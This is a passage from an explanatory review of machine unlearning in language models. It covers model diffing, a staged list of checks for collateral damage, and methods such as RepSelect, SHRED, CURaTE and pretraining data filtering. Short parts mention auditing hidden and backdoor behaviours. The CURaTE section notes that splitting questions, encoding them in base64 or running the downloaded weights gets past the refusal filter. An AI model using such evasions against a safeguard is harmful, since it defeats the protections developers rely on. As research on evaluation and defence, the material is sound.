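One test of amplification used a small Llama model whose fine-tuning data contained 5 per cent bad medical advice. On a question about an unhappy marriage, about 1 in 10,000 ordinary answers was harmful, compared with 1 in 30 with amplification. Developers would therefore need about 90 amplified answers for a 95 per cent chance of seeing a harmful one, but about 30,000 ordinary answers for the same chance. Amplification overstates how often the real model gives harmful answers, so developers still need ordinary answers to measure that rate.

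### Looking inside both models

Comparing two models' outputs can reveal a difference only if some prompt brings it out. Anthropic's *A “diff” tool for AI* (2026) proposes comparing their internal features instead, because people can write benchmarks only for risks they have already thought of. One tool for this is a crosscoder, which learns a shared list of features from both models' activations and identifies those that only one model uses.

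*Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reports that ordinary crosscoders can miss the effects of fine-tuning on a narrow task, and adapts the method to such small changes. Simpler comparisons may also work. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) reports that subtracting the original model's activations from the fine-tuned model's can reveal what the training data was about. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* (2026) reduces the weight change to its strongest direction to isolate behaviour that training introduced.

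Internal access doesn't always give better results. *Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (2026) found that a language model comparing pairs of answers did about as well as a method that compares features of those answers. An internal difference alone doesn't show damage, so someone still has to find a prompt on which the model does worse. Tests on backdoors and other behaviour added by training give little evidence that these methods would detect a lost fact.

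### An order of checks

Developers can start with checks that reuse existing results and leave more demanding searches until later. Each check should include the reference model, since a bad answer is damage only if the model used to give a better one. If developers predicted before training which topics were at risk, they can test those first.

| Check, in order | Cost | Blind spot |
|---|---|---|
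| Count lost answers by subject on benchmarks already run | Almost nothing, if the individual answers are on file | Abilities outside the benchmarks |
| Ask harmless questions with forget-set keywords, alone and next to forget questions | A few hundred questions and a judge model | Damage far from the forget set |
| Put response patterns and contexts from the training data into harmless prompts | Several hundred prompts, with manual review | Patterns that no one thinks to copy |
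| Run a broad set of capability tests | About 19,300 test items per model for CapTrack | Small losses within each ability |
| Compare free answers from both models, with and without amplification | Thousands of answers; amplification also needs both models' token scores | Differences that the chosen prompts don't bring out |
| Compare internal features | Access to both models' weights, and specialist work to interpret the results | Losses that leave no recognisable feature |
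| Train a generator to search for failures | A reinforcement learning run for every changed model | How common the failures are, and fluent but false answers if the judge rewards mainly gibberish |
| Have experts use the model, then release it to a few users | Skilled testers' time and some risk to users | Rare failures and faults that users enjoy |

Developers who repair the model using questions it failed should keep some of those questions out of the retain set. After the repair, they can use the held-out questions to check whether the model has regained the ability or has only learned the examples. They should also retest the model on the forget set, because the repair may have brought back what unlearning removed.

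## Can damage be limited without relying on a preservation set?

Developers can limit damage without training on preservation data, but most methods still require them to choose some data. Some methods restrict which changes unlearning can make, some put a filter in front of an unchanged model, and others keep hazardous text out of pretraining. Except for anchoring the weights, which needs no text, these methods depend on a sample, such as the examples used to train a classifier, and that sample affects which harmless abilities suffer. Null-space methods and Local Teacher Distillation, for example, both use retained data.

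### Avoiding damage instead of repairing it

Most unlearning methods disturb the model and rely on the retain set to repair it as training goes on. *Unlearning Needs to be More Selective*, a progress report from the developers of the RepSelect method, argues that this repair takes a lot of compute because pretraining used so much to tune the weights. It also argues that the repair misses some of the damage, because the retain set is unlikely to reveal everything that unlearning disrupted.

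A model trained to unlearn the sentence "The capital of France is Paris" can become less likely to produce "Paris" by forgetting the fact, by forgetting what "capital" means, or by forgetting that a noun often follows "is". In one experiment, unlearning this sentence also made "The capital of Italy is Rome" less likely, with an effect about 75 per cent as large. If the retain set contains nothing about capitals, the retain loss may do little to make "Rome" likely again.

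The developers' first remedy changed a weight only when the unlearning gradient had the same sign as the gradient on some retain examples, so it still needed a retain set. In the discussion below the report, a reader objected that in one comparison the retain loss had risen so far that the model would be useless. One of the developers replied that slower unlearning would let the repair keep up better, though not perfectly, and would take much longer, so part of the disagreement is about compute.

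### RepSelect step by step

Sondej, Yang and Mahdi (2026), in *RepSelect*, removed the retain loss from training. They had looked at the directions in which a model's activations vary most on hazardous biology text, called its principal components. The largest ones corresponded to common words such as "the" and broad terms such as "virus", which harmless text also needs. Ordinary unlearning pushes hard in these directions. RepSelect holds back from them:

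1. Train a small temporary adapter on the forget set for one epoch, so that the model shows the unwanted behaviour clearly.
2. Go through the forget set once with the adapter on, and add up the gradients that would raise the loss, without changing the weights.
3. Split the total for each weight matrix into directions, and take the 512 strongest.
4. Shrink the total along each of these directions, once on the side of the activations and once on the side of the output gradients.
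5. Remove the adapter and apply what is left as a single update.

Each shrinking step multiplies a direction by λ_min/λ, where λ is its strength and λ_min is the strength of the weakest of the 512 directions. If λ_min is 1, a direction of strength 20 is divided by 20 twice and ends at 0.05, while a direction of strength 1 stays at 1. The directions among the 512 that dominated the original gradient therefore end up contributing the least.

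Sondej and colleagues tested three models on five forget sets, covering hazardous biology, cyber attacks, famous people, animal abuse and flattery. They stopped every method before the model's KL divergence from the original exceeded 0.01 on 128 Wikipedia passages. They then imitated an attacker by fine-tuning each model for ten epochs on separate harmful data of the same kind. The table shows results for Llama-3.1-8B and hazardous biology, all as percentages. The first two columns give the average per-token probability of the correct answers, and the last gives the word overlap between the model's continuations of harmless biology web pages and the real text.

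| Model | Hazardous answers, before attack | Hazardous answers, after attack | Harmless biology text |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 16.0 | 16.8 | 31.3 |
| NPO | 13.7 | 14.8 | 30.7 |
| RepSelect | 2.0 | 3.8 | 30.8 |

Across all 15 combinations of model and forget set, RepSelect lowered the probability after a fine-tuning attack by 4 to 40 times as much as the best of five other methods. MMLU scores fell by at most half a point in the six reported cases. The paper's explanation is that an attacker's fine-tuning concentrates on the same prominent directions as ordinary unlearning, so it easily reverses ordinary unlearning but mostly misses RepSelect's changes.

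The effect was much weaker for behaviour than for facts. On animal abuse, the probability per token after the attack was only about 13 per cent below the original model's. Sondej and colleagues point out that this reduction compounds over a long answer, making a particular 50-token reply about a thousand times less likely. The model might still give a different harmful reply.

### How data choices return in RepSelect

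Measurements by Sondej and colleagues show that the directions RepSelect suppresses are the ones that most distinguish hazardous text from harmless biology text. The ten largest components carried 4.3 times as large a share of the variation in hazardous text as in harmless text, while the ratio for components 300 to 400 was only 1.4. The label "forget-specific", which Sondej and colleagues give to the weaker directions that RepSelect leaves alone, therefore fits poorly. The advantage of these weaker directions is that each carries only about 0.04 per cent of the variation in harmless text, compared with 0.45 per cent for each of the top ten.

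RepSelect seems to work mainly by avoiding heavily used directions. It could still damage an ability that depends on little-used ones, just as protecting the virus direction in the three-weight model moved all the damage to laboratory methods.

The sample used to compute the shared directions also matters. The main experiments used the forget set, but Sondej and colleagues now recommend using the retain set, with stronger shrinking. In the test on famous people with a Qwen model, switching to the retain set lowered the answer probability after the attack from 37.5 to 23.8 per cent. For biology and cyber attacks, the two samples gave almost the same result. The recommended version therefore needs a retain set, but uses it only once, to compute the directions, much as MEMIT uses its Wikipedia sample.

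The Wikipedia passages used to decide when to stop are another choice, and equal disruption on them can hide very different losses elsewhere. When Sondej and colleagues raised the limit on Wikipedia disruption from 0.01 to 0.3, RepSelect's MMLU score fell to 0.494, from 0.713 for the original model, while the other methods stayed at 0.68 or above. At the 0.01 limit, the loss was small, at least on average.

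### Unlearning only selected tokens

Another way to limit damage is to forget less text. Sondej and colleagues found that short sentences stating only the hazardous fact caused much less disruption than padded paraphrases. Token selection similarly leaves words such as "that" and "she" out of the forget loss.

In *Not Every Token Needs Forgetting*, Wan, Ramakrishna and colleagues (2025) choose which tokens to unlearn by comparing two assistant models, typically one trained on all the data and one trained only on the retain set. If the models give a token very different probabilities, the method unlearns that token and the two on either side. It also trains on the whole retain set with the ordinary loss, so it uses that set twice. On a benchmark of BBC news articles, the score for retained knowledge was 0.55 before unlearning and 0.17 after gradient ascent with a retain loss. Token selection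 raised it only to 0.19 or 0.20.

Other methods select tokens differently. Koh, Baek and colleagues (2026), in *Forget What Matters, Keep the Rest*, focus on positions where the model is uncertain about the next token, which tend to carry more information. *Learning What to Forget* (2026) learns each token's weight from its conflict with retain data, so its selection depends on the retain set.

*SHRED* (Hu, Rostami and colleagues, 2026) uses no retain set. It ranks the tokens in each forget passage by the probability that the original model gives them. The less likely half tends to contain names, dates and other specific facts, and training pushes the probability of the correct tokens in that half towards zero. A KL loss keeps the model's predictions as they were for the other half, so the ordinary words of the forget text serve as the preservation data.

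The table shows what this protected on TOFU, with the average probability of correct answers in the first three rows. Unlike SHRED, gradient difference used a retain set in training.

| Knowledge tested | Original | Gradient difference | SHRED |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retained invented authors | 0.99 | 0.89 | 0.74 |
| Real authors | 0.07 | 0.06 | 0.25 |
| World facts | 0.02 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| Overall utility score | 0.63 | 0.63 | 0.66 |

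SHRED had the best overall score but also the largest loss on the authors it was supposed to keep. The model had learned the invented authors at the expense of real ones, and SHRED partly reversed this. The method is also poorly suited to hazardous biology, because it can't remove a concept that never appears in the forget text.

### A filter in front of an unchanged model

Bae and colleagues' method, CURaTE, blocks forbidden questions before they reach the language model and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Before launch, the team trains a small embedding model to recognise when two questions ask for the same thing. Each deletion request then adds one embedding to a list. If a user's prompt is similar enough to anything on the list, the system refuses. In one test, adding a batch of requests from three people took an average of 0.04 seconds, compared with 3 to 5.5 minutes for methods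 that changed the weights.

Any prompt that passes the filter gets the same answer as before, so the only possible collateral damage is wrong refusals. After Bae and colleagues blocked all the questions in TruthfulQA, accuracy on general common-sense questions fell only from 82.6 to 81.5 per cent, but the score on harmless questions that resembled the blocked ones fell from 0.70 to 0.59. The corresponding loss on TOFU was negligible.

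The filter's training examples now determine where the damage falls. Bae and colleagues took 6,000 questions from a public dataset and had a language model write paraphrases and look-alikes with different answers. The filter learns from the look-alikes which questions to let through. When the team replaced them with random questions, the share of refusals that were correct dropped from 90 to 58 per cent. The harmless test questions were generated with instructions very similar to those used for the look-alikes, so the filter may do worse on real users' questions. The team also chose the similarity threshold, setting it at 0.8 for two benchmarks and 0.9 for the other two.

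CURaTE deliberately leaves the knowledge in the model, so anyone who can download the weights can access it by running the model without the filter. At a threshold of 0.8, the filter caught only 41 per cent of forbidden questions that had been split into parts, and questions encoded as base64 were much harder to detect. The filter also classifies each prompt as a whole, so when a prompt combines a forbidden question with a permitted one, the model answers both or neither.

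### Filtering text before pretraining

A developer who controls pretraining can filter out hazardous text from the start, which avoids the damage an unlearning step could cause. But the model then can't learn from any harmless documents that the filter removes by mistake.

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) trained models with 6.9 billion parameters on filtered text. They used a language model to extract a list of suspicious terms from the biology papers in Li and colleagues' forget set. The strict filter removed every document that contained at least two of these terms, which was 8.42 per cent of the pretraining documents. A gentler filter, used for the last phase of training, instead passed such documents to a classifier trained on 198,184 labelled examples, including general biology to show it what to keep. The team chose to err on the side of removing too much.

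Deep Ignorance filtered text about biological threats out of the pretraining data and found no loss in abilities unrelated to biology. The filtered models also resisted 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on biothreat text, more than ten times as much as models with safeguards added after pretraining. But the filtered models could still use hazardous information that appeared in the prompt. Circuit breaking, which trains on a preservation set, made this harder, and combining it with filtering gave the best protection across attacks.

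In *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, Rathi and Radford (2026) removed individual tokens from the training data instead of whole documents. They used medicine as a stand-in for hazardous knowledge and tried to remove it while preserving biology. A classifier identified the medical tokens. To label text for it, they used features found inside another language model, which Claude had judged to be medical or not. For the same loss of medical knowledge, removing tokens harmed biology less than removing documents did. In their largest model, with 1.8 billion parameters, scores on two medical exams fell to about the level of guessing. Performance in biology declined slightly and performance in more distant subjects did not decline, so the unintended damage was again limited to knowledge close to the target.

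Both teams also had to decide what counted as harmless. O'Brien and colleagues left virology out of their test of ordinary biology because it overlapped with the hazardous questions. Rathi and Radford classed virology as medicine. A filter could therefore remove introductory virology, which Li and colleagues wanted to keep, without lowering either team's scores on the knowledge it wanted to keep.

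Measuring the damage is also expensive, because a filtered model has no earlier version to compare it with. Both teams therefore trained a second model on unfiltered text. Doing the same would roughly double a large developer's pretraining costs. Filtering also can't be used to meet deletion requests that arrive after training.

### Why developers should still keep a retain set

A retain set can protect knowledge that selective methods are not designed to protect. On TOFU, gradient difference preserved knowledge about the retained authors better than SHRED did, and CEU, which also uses a retain set, kept the score for those authors at 0.99. These methods differ in more than their data, but the result is expected because the ordinary words in one author's biography contain no facts about the other authors.

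Collecting a retain set takes time, and Bae and colleagues argue that this delay is unacceptable when deletion requests must take effect immediately. But the set doesn't have to be complete. The null-space method in *Disentangling Forgetting from Utility* (2026) uses an approximate retain set, made of text close to the forget set and general text such as Wikipedia. Since small samples can protect much of a model's general ability, most of the effort can go into choosing the text close to the forget set.

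Even if developers never train on harmless examples closely related to the target, they need them to test whether a selective method has spared related harmless abilities. The examples also record which abilities developers have decided to keep, which can't be determined by ranking directions or tokens. For instance, developers have to decide whether a model that has lost its knowledge of biological weapons should still be able to teach introductory virology.
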